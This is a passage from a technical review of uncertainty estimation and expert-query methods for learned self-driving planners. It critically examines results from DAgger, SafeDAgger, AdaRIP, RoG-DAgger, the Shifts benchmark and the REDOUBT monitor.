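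The planner measures uncertainty by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. It discards every action whose coefficient exceeds a threshold and picks the remaining action with the highest mean value. If none remain, it uses a fallback. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.02 and an action's ten estimates have a mean of 50. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the coefficient is 0.01 and the planner keeps the action. If it is 2, the coefficient is 0.04 and the planner discards the action, even if it has the highest mean.

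This ratio is an imperfect measure of missing training data because it depends on the action's value as well as on the disagreement. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, and the standard deviation is 0.03. An action with a mean value of 0.9 then has a coefficient of about 0.03, and one with a mean value of 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.3. A limit on the coefficient therefore tends to reject low-value actions, which may well be good for safety.

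In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained such a planner to drive a 16-metre truck on a one-way, three-lane highway. The surrounding cars had desired speeds between 15 and 35 metres per second. In ordinary traffic, the coefficient for the chosen action settled around 0.01, so they set the threshold at 0.02. The fallback was to stay in the lane and brake at 4 metres per second squared.

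The researchers then tested situations missing from the training. With an oncoming vehicle, the coefficient was consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold. In another test, a vehicle had stopped in the truck's lane while slower traffic blocked the next lane. A standard planner with a single network braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's mean values were also highest for keeping the current speed, which would have caused a crash. But as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, the uncertainty exceeded the threshold and the truck braked hard. It needed about 78 metres to stop from 25 metres per second.

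In a third test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, or about 200 km/h. The standard planner pulled out in front of it and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave its highest values to changing lanes, but with a coefficient above 0.025. Braking gently in the lane had a coefficient of about 0.015, so the truck did that and overtook once the speeding car had passed. The planner could therefore reject one risky action without giving up control. The margin was small, though, and a threshold of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change. The tests were also individual demonstrations, so they don't provide a collision rate.

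*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) describes a larger test, in which the planner had to cross an intersection with one to four other vehicles. During training, the desired speeds of these vehicles were between 8 and 12 metres per second. In test drives under the same conditions, the coefficient averaged 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 for 99% of decisions, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.2. The fallback was to give way, braking at up to 10 metres per second squared.

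Without the threshold, the ensemble still had occasional collisions under training conditions. With it, there were none in 100 test episodes, which is still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%. The researchers then raised the other vehicles' speeds in steps to 20 metres per second. The threshold prevented most of the resulting collisions, and the planner used its fallback more often as the speeds moved further from the training range. In one example, both the ensemble and a standard planner predicted that they would cross ahead of a car approaching at 20 metres per second. Both plans would have led to a collision, but the threshold made the ensemble planner stop in time.

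This is good evidence that the method can detect when a familiar quantity, such as speed, leaves its usual range. A roundabout changes the layout of the road and the rules for using it, which is harder to detect. Stopping was also unusually safe in the intersection test, because all the other vehicles were on the crossing road and none could hit the car from behind.

### Braking when sampled trajectories vary

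Wintel and colleagues' diffusion planner, EnDfuser, uses a signal that takes less computation than training ten networks. It brakes when the speeds of its sampled trajectories vary too much. As described earlier, this raised the driving score on one benchmark and reduced collisions on another.

Both effects are small compared with the noise. The score on the first benchmark, LAV, rose from 76.4 to 78.1. This benchmark uses two towns absent from the training data. The researchers trained three copies of the planner and tested each nine times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Even if all 27 tests were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, so the gain of 1.7 could be due to chance.

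The drop in collisions on the second benchmark, Longest6, looks weaker still. When the car braked at a speed variance above 0.4, the rate fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, a difference of about four collisions over the benchmark's 54 kilometres. With a threshold of 0.3, which makes the car brake more often, the rate was 1.11, about the same as with no rule. Wintel and colleagues also write that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of roughly 700,000 frames, which would be fewer than seven frames. Braking in so few frames seems unlikely to have prevented four collisions, so either the percentage is a misprint or the drop was mostly luck.

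Braking more often also lowers the car's average speed, which might prevent crashes by itself. The researchers tested this by making the car drive slightly slower all the time, trying two speed reductions. The larger reduction raised the LAV score by about as much as the braking rule did but caused more timeouts. They conclude that the rule tends to brake at the right moments, which is plausible but hard to confirm with differences this small.

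The spread of the trajectories may reflect several acceptable options rather than ignorance. For example, if half of the trajectories wait at a junction and half creep forward at 1.3 metres per second, the speed variance is 0.42 and the car brakes, although both options may be fine.

Wintel and colleagues examined the 100 moments with the highest variance in one Longest6 evaluation. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, and 36 of these involved a lane change or a junction. They found no visible cause for the other 17. The car collided in 7 of the 100 scenes and behaved unsafely in another 9. Because Longest6 uses the same towns as the training data, most of the variance probably came from what other drivers might do, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that variance alone can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Their rule may therefore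 serve as a general caution signal near traffic, but it gives only weak evidence that a scene is unfamiliar.

### Is an unfamiliar scene a dangerous one?

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would be of limited use if planners drove well in most of them. Several simulator studies from 2026 measured how well planners drive in such scenes without an uncertainty estimate or fallback.

The flow-matching planner in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* learned from about 35 simulated hours of driving on city streets and roundabouts in Parma, Italy. The researchers tested it on similar scenes and on unfamiliar ones, which were highways with speeds up to 90 km/h and city scenes from other parts of the map. It collided in 3.75% of familiar episodes and 2.75% of unfamiliar ones, and left the drivable area in 6.25% and 2%, respectively. The 2.75% figure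 can't come from the 100 unfamiliar episodes the paper describes, so either some ran more than once or there is a mistake.

Highways were easier, even though they were new to the planner, because they have no tight turns and fewer conflicts with other traffic. The planner also received a clean overhead map of its route and the drivable area, which look much the same on any road. It had more trouble staying centered in its lane at high speed. But a car that abstained in every unfamiliar scene would have stopped on highways it could mostly handle, where stopping is especially dangerous.

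The number of unfamiliar features doesn't predict the danger either. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) changed five factors separately and together: the type of area, season, weather, time of day and kind of road user. They used VISTA, a simulator that re-renders real recordings from the car's new position. On average across their planners, moving from the countryside to a city or from day to night lowered success by about 31%, while light rain lowered it by about 7%. The table shows some results for one planner trained only in the countryside on dry summer days with other cars.

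| Test condition | Factors changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0 | 100% |
| City | 1 | 60.6% |
| Countryside at night | 1 | 92.1% |
| City at night | 2 | 84.8% |
| Countryside in winter snow | 2 | 99.1% |
| Countryside in winter snow, with animals | 3 | 98.7% |

Snow and animals together made almost no difference, while a city on an ordinary day caused many failures. The city was easier at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make the important edges stand out. The night recordings may instead come from easier roads. Success meant driving for only 200 steps, or less than seven seconds, so these figures are weak evidence about whole trips.

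What counts as unfamiliar depends on the data used to train the planner's image features as well as on the driving recordings. The planner in the table uses features from BLIP-2, a large network trained on images and text from the internet. Planners with features from BLIP-2 or either of two similar networks succeeded in 85% to 90% of tests with three changed factors, compared with 49% for a planner of the same type without such features. BLIP-2 takes about 2.4 seconds per image, which is far too long for a moving car, but a smaller network called DINO was nearly as robust and took about 40 milliseconds.

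Results from the Fail2Drive benchmark suggest that a better predictor of danger is whether the unfamiliar scene calls for a different action. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared the four strongest planners on four categories of unfamiliar scene, using a combined measure of driving score and success rate. When the new element was irrelevant, such as a construction site in the next lane, performance barely changed. When the car had to brake for an unusual object, a response it had already learned for similar ones, performance fell by 7.2%. Performance fell by 33.6% when the car had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles or layouts, and by 53.6% when the car needed behaviour that its training rarely showed, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

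The most extreme test put a wall across the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road on it. All four planners fell from nearly perfect scores to zero, including one whose laser readings should have shown a solid surface. In a different case, PlanT 2.0 swerved around a harmless mailbox on the centre line, risking a collision with other traffic. A detector that measured only novelty could raise the same alarm for the mailbox as for the wall.

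Results from new towns vary just as widely. The policy in *CORAL* (2026) learned to drive from laser readings in CARLA's Town05. It succeeded in 68% to 99% of runs across eight towns, seven of them new, and in at least 93% of runs in Town03. *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) reached only 36.6% in Town03 but 85.6% in Town04. Three methods compared in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained in Town02 and averaged 5.8% to 14.3% over four new towns, with Town04 among the hardest. These studies used different sensors, routes and training methods, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But they show that a town can be easy for one planner and very hard for another, so engineers can't label a scene as dangerous without considering which planner is driving.

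Failures also differ in how much harm they do, which matters a great deal when choosing a fallback but isn't reflected in the success rate. DriveVLM-RL had the lowest success rate of the three methods in the new towns, but its average collision speed was 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. Since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, its typical collision would be about a fifth as severe.

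### What simulators leave out

In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same scene, change one thing and see whether the car crashes. Fail2Drive's paired routes do this for unfamiliar objects, and Hoel and colleagues did it by running the same planner with and without its threshold. On a real road, such experiments would be dangerous, and researchers could not reproduce the same traffic.

The simulators in these studies simplify the world in ways that could favour or penalise a planner. The simulator used for the flow-matching planner has no sensor noise, hidden objects or errors in the car's estimated position. The other drivers mostly follow simple rules, so they may not react as people would to a car that suddenly stops. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads, though not sufficient. Whether it is necessary is debatable, because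 a planner trained on real camera images could fail in CARLA just because the simulated images look different from real ones.

A simulator also can't show how often unfamiliar scenes occur on real roads, because the researchers decide which ones to include. Suppose a car fails once in every 10,000 kilometres of ordinary driving, and RIP reduces its failure rate in unfamiliar scenes from 80% to 58%, as at CARNOVEL's roundabouts. If the car meets one such scene every 1,000 kilometres, RIP prevents about 24% of the car's failures. If it meets one every 100,000 kilometres, RIP prevents about 2%.

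The benchmarks also cover a limited variety of scenes. Fail2Drive has 17 kinds of unfamiliar scene, and the CARNOVEL results above cover three. Developers can prepare a planner for these kinds once they are public, but a real car will also meet scenes that nobody thought to include in a benchmark.

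## Asking an expert and learning from the answer

A car that abstains in an unfamiliar scene avoids one risk, but it will be just as uncertain the next time it encounters that scene. If an expert shows it what to do, the planner can train on the scene and the expert's answer.

### DAgger

The standard method for this is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross and colleagues introduced it in the 2011 paper that also states the T²ε bound on compounding error. It works in rounds:

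1. Record the expert driving and train a planner on the recordings.
2. Let the planner drive, and save every scene it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those scenes.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new planner on the total, and go back to step 2.

The planner's mistakes determine which scenes the expert labels. If it drifts to the right, the next round of training includes the expert's correction from that position. After the last round, engineers keep whichever planner did best in validation.

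Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. In each round, a person gave the correct steering for about 1,000 images, or one lap of driving. After 15 rounds, the planner never drove the kart off the track. Training on more laps driven by the person instead did not improve the planner, because those laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes.

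The guarantee for DAgger is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

As before, J is the expected total cost, π* is the expert and T is the number of decisions. ε is now the error rate of the best single planner across all the scenes visited during training, including those the learners reached by mistake. The new term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is at most 5. For a 40-second drive with 400 decisions and an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound is then 2 plus the constant, compared with 160 for plain imitation.

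The bound has several conditions. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T and the quadratic growth returns. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT, although 15 were enough for the kart. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, which has a single best solution. The kart's linear controller met this condition, but deep networks don't. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of drive that the training included, so a planner that practised in a town without roundabouts would have no guarantee at its first roundabout.

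DAgger needs a lot of the expert's time, because the expert must label every scene the planner reaches. Fifteen laps of the kart track required about 15,000 labels. At the controller's rate of five steering updates a second, that is about 50 minutes of work for one track at a fixed speed.

People also give poor answers when they don't fully control the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a person steers by watching how the car responds. If the planner is driving, the person's steering has no effect. If control switches at random, as in one version of DAgger, the car seems to respond late and the person may overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and keeps control until the car is safe again, and only this driving becomes new training data.

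Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car driving among simulated obstacles. With this method, the car had no collisions and never left the road. It had one collision and one road departure with standard DAgger, and one collision and six road departures with plain imitation. The comparison planners each drove only about a kilometre, so the researchers treat these results as a reason for further tests, not as proof.

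Their more useful result may be a way to set the abstention threshold. They recorded how much the members of an ensemble disagreed each time the person took over, and used the average of the last quarter of these values as the threshold. In simulation, the finished planner had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it. Engineers can therefore use human takeovers to choose the threshold, at least on a simple road with parked cars.

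### SafeDAgger

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduced the number of questions to the expert by adding a second network. This safety network receives the planner's internal summary of the camera image and predicts, without asking the expert, whether the planner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. If it predicts a large difference, the expert takes over, and only these scenes go into the training data. Both networks train again after each round.

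Zhang and Cho used the racing simulator TORCS, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. Their expert was a rule-based driver that knew the exact positions of the other cars. They set the threshold so that roughly a fifth of the first training examples counted as unsafe.

Over three rounds, SafeDAgger collected 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 expert answers. Standard DAgger collected up to 390,000 in each round, from which Zhang and Cho drew random samples of the same sizes for training. At 30 images a second, the totals come to about 39 minutes of expert driving for SafeDAgger and up to 11 hours for DAgger. The SafeDAgger planner improved much faster than the DAgger planner, and after the third round it drove the test tracks perfectly on its own. Since both planners trained on equal amounts of new data, the advantage probably came from SafeDAgger's selection of harder scenes.

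The safety network also worked as an abstention rule. With its help, even the first planner, trained only by imitation, completed the test drives without failure. The expert took over 7.11% of the time in tests without traffic and 10.81% in tests with traffic, and these shares fell as training continued.

SafeDAgger has two weaknesses as a safety device. The threshold applies only to steering, so a planner that steers correctly but fails to brake for a stopped car counts as safe. The safety network can also be confidently wrong on an unfamiliar road, such as a roundabout. The test tracks were new, but they were still racing tracks with the same kind of traffic, so the experiment doesn't measure this risk.

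### AdaRIP

Filos and colleagues addressed this by using ensemble variance to decide when to ask. Their method, adaptive robust imitative planning (AdaRIP), trains the same models as RIP and then repeats the following steps while driving:

1. Plan a trajectory with RIP.
2. Compute its variance across the models.
3. If the variance is below the threshold, drive the trajectory.
4. If it is above, ask the expert for a trajectory and drive that one instead.
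5. Store the scene and the expert's answer, and update the models on the stored answers.

The researchers use validation data to set the threshold that gives a chosen rate of missed dangers. To update the models, the method can use any technique that learns from a few examples.

The tests of AdaRIP used the CARNOVEL tasks on which RIP had done worst, with CARLA's autopilot as the expert. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. In the illustrated examples, a planner without adaptation detected that the scene was unfamiliar but still failed, while the adapted planner's uncertainty fell and it drove safely.

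This shows that the loop can work, but it is weaker evidence that AdaRIP queries the expert at the right moments, because more demonstrations of a roundabout should help almost any planner. Filos and colleagues don't report a comparison with a planner that requests the same number of demonstrations at random moments, which would show whether the variance identifies the useful ones. A mistake that all of AdaRIP's models share also won't trigger a query.

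Filos and colleagues warn that AdaRIP is "prone to catastrophic forgetting and sample-inefficiency", and they leave both problems to future work. Catastrophic forgetting means that a network trained on new examples gets worse at what it learned before. For example, a planner that has just been trained on roundabouts might start to curve to the right at ordinary crossings. AdaRIP is especially prone to this because it updates the models on the stored answers, whereas DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far. Sample inefficiency means that AdaRIP may need many demonstrations to learn one new manoeuvre.

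### RoG-DAgger

A method from August 2026 applies the same idea to a large modern driving model and avoids some of these problems. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, took SimLingo, an end-to-end model that drives from a front camera, and let it drive in CARLA until it got into trouble. They don't use the model's uncertainty. Instead, an expert with access to the simulator's data takes over in any of three situations:

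- **Infraction:** the car has a collision, leaves its lane or runs a red light or stop sign.
- **Imminent collision:** a short simulation predicts a crash that full braking can't prevent. The expert usually takes over with about a second left, while swerving or slowing can still avoid the crash.
- **Stuck:** the car has barely moved for 200 frames (about 10 seconds), although the expert would have driven on.

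After an infraction, the training data also includes the two seconds before it, labelled with what the expert would have done at each moment. The expert's answers therefore need to be good. Zhong and colleagues first checked PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert used in earlier work, and found that about 30% of its plans in the two seconds before a collision would still have led to a crash. PDM-Lite follows a fixed path and can only brake, which is often too late. The researchers let their own expert shift the path sideways by up to 3 metres, and did not show it any road users that the model's camera could not see.

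The researchers collected about 51,000 examples and mixed them with the original training data, three new examples to each old one, to reduce forgetting. The driving score in the table is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for infractions.

| Test | Measure | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive (short, familiar kinds of scene) | Success rate | 67.3% | 73.5% |
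| Longest6 v2 (long routes) | Driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar routes | Success rate | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar routes | Success rate | 55.0% | 66.0% |

The gain on unfamiliar routes is the most interesting, because the extra training did not include those scenes. It came mainly from scenes that call for unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In these scenes, a combined measure of driving score and success doubled from 31 to 62. The model seems to have learned more generally to slow down when its path is blocked, but it still failed in 80% of runs with a wall across the road. In scenes where the new element was irrelevant, its score fell from 87 to 81. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it had become too cautious near construction sites.

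PDM-Lite drove better than the new expert, succeeding on 92% of Bench2Drive routes against 82%, but it was not a better teacher. When it taught the model in a more conventional DAgger setup, without the imminent-collision trigger, the model's success rate was 66.7%, barely above the 66.4% of the SimLingo version that Zhong and colleagues started from. The missing trigger may explain part of the difference between the two experts' teaching results. Still, expert answers seem to help only if they would have worked from the car's position and if the car's own sensors show the reason for them.

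### How much advice to take

Too much help can also slow learning. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* describes a planner that controls only the car's acceleration and learns by trial and error to cross intersections without traffic lights. During training, it requests advice from CARLA's rule-based driver when its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty is high compared with recent values. It then follows the expert for several steps and cannot request advice again for several more. The expert's actions are rewarded by the same rules as the planner's own, so the planner can learn to ignore bad advice.

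The table shows success rates at intersections that were absent from the training. The expert was not available during these tests.

| Training | Dense traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step of advice at a time, up to 50% of training | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps at a time, up to 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Five steps at a time, up to 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
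| Five steps at a time, up to 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

A single step of advice made little difference, probably because it shows only part of a manoeuvre. The planner did worse with advice for up to 75% of training than with no advice. The results varied by about 3 to 9 percentage points between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The researchers also had the trained car abstain by braking to a stop when its aleatoric uncertainty was in the top tenth of values from validation. This rule responds to risky traffic rather than missing training data. It raised success to only 76.1% in dense traffic and 67.2% in the densest.

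The rule for asking during training would not transfer well to the road. It compares the car's uncertainty with a percentile of recent values. Some values always lie above that percentile, so the car would keep asking even after it had learned to handle every scene it encountered.

### Real experts are slow and sometimes wrong

In all the CARLA experiments above, the expert was a program that answered immediately and knew the exact state of the simulation. A person needs time to understand the scene, so the car must usually slow down or stop first. If it stops at the entrance to a roundabout and a person takes over, for example, it can learn how to set off from there, but not how it should have approached.

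People also make mistakes, and an uncertainty-based method may hide them. Suppose a remote assistant misreads the scene and directs the car left at the roundabout. AdaRIP would store this answer and train every model on it. The models would then agree on the left turn, their variance would fall below the threshold, and the car would stop asking for help there.

Even an expert's correct answer can mislead the planner if the expert knows something the car can't observe. If a driver brakes for a cyclist hidden from the car's camera, the training example contains only a clear road and an instruction to brake. Zhong and colleagues could remove such examples because they could check what was visible in the simulator. Engineers with real recordings would have to work out what was visible from sensor data that may not contain the cyclist.

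### Learning on the road or between releases

AdaRIP updates its models while the car is driving, which conflicts with testing software before release. To show with 95% confidence that a planner causes less than one serious crash per million kilometres, engineers need about three million kilometres of driving without such a crash. Strictly, that evidence applies only to the version they tested. If each car learned from the answers to its own questions, the cars in a fleet would soon have different, untested planners. An update can also make the abstention threshold wrong, because it changes how much the models disagree.

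The usual reply is that cars can collect difficult cases on the road while engineers retrain the planner offline. This amounts to DAgger with long rounds, in which a fleet drives one version of the planner and its failures become training data for the next. Engineers can filter out bad answers, mix in old data, check for forgetting and reset the threshold before they release the new version.

*Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes a system that learns from human takeovers of cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, with drivers or safety testers ready to intervene. At each takeover, the car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. This produced 11,162 usable recordings, or about 186 hours of driving. The part before a takeover shows the planner's mistake but not what it should have done, so the researchers trained a separate network to score trajectories, used it to correct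 some of these examples, and retrained the planner offline.

Offline retraining is slower and doesn't help the car that is at the roundabout now. Until the next release, every car in the fleet that arrives there still needs a safe fallback. Takeovers also capture only the problems a person noticed. About 36% of the raw recordings in the Chinese cities involved navigation and 34% involved lane changes, so rare dangers may make up a small part of the data.

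Ensemble variance could help find cases that people miss. A car can save a scene for later labelling without stopping, so a false alarm uses only some storage and a few minutes of an expert's time. Engineers could therefore set a much lower variance threshold for saving a scene than for abstaining.

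## Tests on recorded human driving

Recordings of real traffic contain scenes that researchers did not invent, so they are a useful check on the simulator results. In a typical test, a model is given the first few seconds of a recorded scene and predicts where a driver went next. Most of these tests are open-loop, meaning that the model's predictions do not affect what happens in the scene.

### RIP on nuScenes

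Filos and colleagues tested RIP on nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. The task did not provide destinations, so the planner looked only for the trajectory that an expert would be most likely to drive. In the table, the average error is the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions over all time steps, and the final error is the distance at the last step.

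| Planner | Average error, Boston | Final error, Boston | Final error, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.64 m | 8.22 m | 8.91 m |
| Ensemble, best case | 3.53 m | 7.92 m | 8.39 m |
| RIP, mean of logs | 3.39 m | 7.62 m | 8.19 m |
| RIP, worst case | 3.29 m | 7.45 m | 8.09 m |

With the worst-case rule, the average error in Boston fell about 10%, from 3.64 to 3.29 metres. Both figures have standard errors of 0.05 metres or less, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

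RIP therefore forecasts driving better than a single model, but this test does not measure whether it can detect distribution shift. Filos and colleagues used the standard nuScenes split into training and test scenes, and they note that they could not guarantee any shift between the two. The error also depends only on the chosen trajectory, so a planner whose variance rose in every unfamiliar scene would score the same as one whose variance was random if both chose the same trajectories.

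Some of the accuracy gain on nuScenes probably comes from having several models rather than from caution, since several models can help in familiar scenes too. The best-case rule also beat the single model here, unlike at CARNOVEL's roundabouts, and its gain in Boston was about a third as large as the worst-case rule's.

### The Shifts dataset

A test of shift detection needs scenes known to differ from the training data. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides 600,000 ten-second scenes for this purpose, which the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex recorded in six places in Russia, Israel and the United States. A model receives the first five seconds of a scene and predicts where other vehicles will go in the next five. This tests prediction, not planning, but RIP's models can do either because both require estimating where a driver will go.

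The training set consists of 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain, sleet or snow. The final test combines 26,865 more scenes of the same kind with 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some of them in bad weather. The best version of RIP had an average error, weighted by the model's confidence in each predicted trajectory, of 1.03 metres in Moscow and 1.30 metres in the other two cities.

### Error-retention curves

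Malinin and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty is high when its predictions are bad. They assumed that the scenes with the highest uncertainty go to a human who always gives the right answer. This reduces the error in those scenes to zero and lowers the mean error over all scenes. An error-retention curve plots this mean against the share of scenes left to the model.

Suppose four scenes have errors of 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 4.0, for a mean of 1.4. If a handed-over scene counts as zero error, handing over the worst scene lowers the mean to 0.4, while handing over the best lowers it only to 1.35.

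| Scenes handed over | Worst first | Random order, on average | Best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The area under the curve combines this into one number, and lower is better. Here it is about 0.33 for the perfect order, 0.70 for a random order and 1.08 for the worst possible order.

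Better forecasts also reduce the area, even if the uncertainty score is useless, so the area has to be read alongside the mean error. If all four errors were half as large, a random order would give an area of 0.35, almost as low as the perfect order gives with the original errors. The method also assumes that asking for help carries no penalty and always brings an immediate, correct answer, which a moving car can't count on.

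### RIP could rank errors but not recognise a new city

Malinin and colleagues tested two versions of RIP, one using behaviour-cloning networks and the other using the density model from Rhinehart and colleagues' planner. They tested each version with one model and with five. The uncertainty scores separated shifted scenes from familiar ones with an AUROC between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing. In all four comparisons, the AUROC was slightly lower with five models than with one.

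The same scores were quite good at ranking errors. The error in the next table is a corrected negative log-likelihood, which is low if the model gave high confidence to a trajectory close to the real one. A random order produces a straight line, so the area under it is half the mean error.

| RIP with five models | Mean error | Area for a random order | Measured area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 65.2 | 32.6 | 10.6 |
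| Density model | 56.7 | 28.4 | 15.2 |

The behaviour-cloning version made worse forecasts by this measure, but its scores identified the bad ones better. Its area was about a third of the random value, compared with just over half for the density model.

Malinin and colleagues suggest that detection failed because of "significant data uncertainty in all cases", meaning aleatoric uncertainty. A junction where another car may turn either way should give a high uncertainty score in both Moscow and Tel Aviv, so the score can't distinguish the cities. It can still rank errors, because forecasts at such junctions are often wrong. The choice of scenes may have made detection worse, because Yandex deliberately included more scenes in which its own prediction system had made mistakes, so even the familiar scenes are harder to predict than ordinary traffic.

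The type of score probably matters too, because the benchmark's score was not RIP's variance, which measures disagreement between models and so requires more than one. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (Kose, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes the benchmark's score as the negative average log-likelihood of the model's top trajectories. This score rises whenever the predictions are spread out, whatever the reason.

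The weather forecasting part of Shifts supports this explanation. Its shifted data came from colder climates and a different time of year. Scores based on disagreement between ten models detected the shifted data with an AUROC of 78% to 84%, while scores for total uncertainty reached at most 66%. Total uncertainty was slightly better at identifying bad forecasts. A disagreement score might therefore have done better on the driving scenes, though a table of weather measurements is a very different input from a driving scene.

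Some of the shift may also have been missing from the models' input, an overhead picture of lanes, traffic lights and tracked road users with one pixel per square metre. The picture doesn't show snow, so the weather could affect the score only through the positions and movements of road users.

### Later results on Shifts

The largest early improvement came from better forecasts. *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes the system that came second in a competition on this dataset. The system represents lanes and road users as a graph and uses a separate network to estimate uncertainty. The area under its retention curve was 2.6, compared with 10.6 for RIP.

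But Pustynnikov and Eremeev's model also had a much lower mean error, 15.6 compared with 65.2 for RIP. With an error that low, ranking the examples at random would give an area of 7.8, which is lower than RIP's. The model's measured area was 34% of its random value, while the area for RIP's behaviour-cloning version was 32% of its own. By this rough comparison, the new uncertainty score ranked errors no better than the old one. Pustynnikov and Eremeev conclude that their model can detect out-of-distribution examples, but they don't report an AUROC for that task.

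Kose and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a training term that penalises a model for being confident about bad forecasts or unsure about good ones. The area fell by about 21%, although the average forecast error fell by only 2% to 5%. They did not test whether the resulting scores could identify shifted scenes.

Ranking errors and recognising unfamiliar scenes may need separate scores. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, attached two modules to a forecasting network. One uses a mixture of bell curves to estimate how common the network's internal summary of a scene was in training, and flags summaries with a low density. The other predicts the size of the forecast's error. The first module's AUROC on Shifts was 56.8%, better than RIP's but still poor.

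De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, raised this to 71.0%. Their method relies on the fact that the car already knows what happened in the last few seconds:

1. Keep the forecasting network's scene encoder fixed.
2. Train a new network to predict the second half of a vehicle's recorded past from the first half.
3. On the road, make this prediction and compare it with what the vehicle actually did.
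4. Compute how strongly the loss would change if the values entering the new network's last layer changed slightly. The size of this gradient is the score.

The loss alone did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 51%. Gradients taken at two other places in the network reached only 59% to 60%. De Vita and colleagues argue that the gradient reflects how much the network's internal state would have to change to fit the scene. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the last layer works so much better. If they chose the layer by its results on the same test scenes, the 71% is somewhat inflated.

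They also tested the method on the Argoverse dataset, after removing right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data. It recognised the missing kinds of driving with an AUROC of 70% to 79%, compared with 55% to 71% for the best of three older methods in each test.

An AUROC of 71% is still far too low for a car. If the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gives false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes would catch only about 19% of shifted ones.

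### REDOUBT: checking the scene and the plan

Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *REDOUBT* (2025), applied similar ideas to planning the car's own trajectory. They attached REDOUBT, a two-part monitor, to four learned planners: PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope.

The first part scores the scene. It uses flow matching to estimate the density of the planner's internal summary of the scene, then combines this with a measure of the planner's confidence in its candidate trajectories. The second part scores the plan by predicting the chance of a collision that is the car's fault, the chance of leaving the drivable area, and the distance between the plan and the human's trajectory.

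Few recorded drives contain collisions, so Wang and colleagues trained the risk predictions on labels computed from geometry. They covered the car's outline with circles and labeled a trajectory risky if the circles came too close to an obstacle or the road edge. The monitor adds 3 to 11 milliseconds per plan, which is short enough for use in a car.

The test used nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives that sorts scenes into 73 types. Wang and colleagues treated the more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rarer half as unfamiliar. They trained the planners only on the familiar types. The table shows averages over the four planners. The third column is the share of unfamiliar scenes that passed the scene-score threshold, which was set so that 95% of familiar scenes passed.

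| Type of test | AUROC | Rare scenarios accepted | AUROC of the best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 85.2% | 55.1% | 75.7% |
| Closed-loop, other road users don't react | 83.0% | 59.7% | 75.5% |
| Closed-loop, other road users react | 82.1% | 61.5% | 75.7% |

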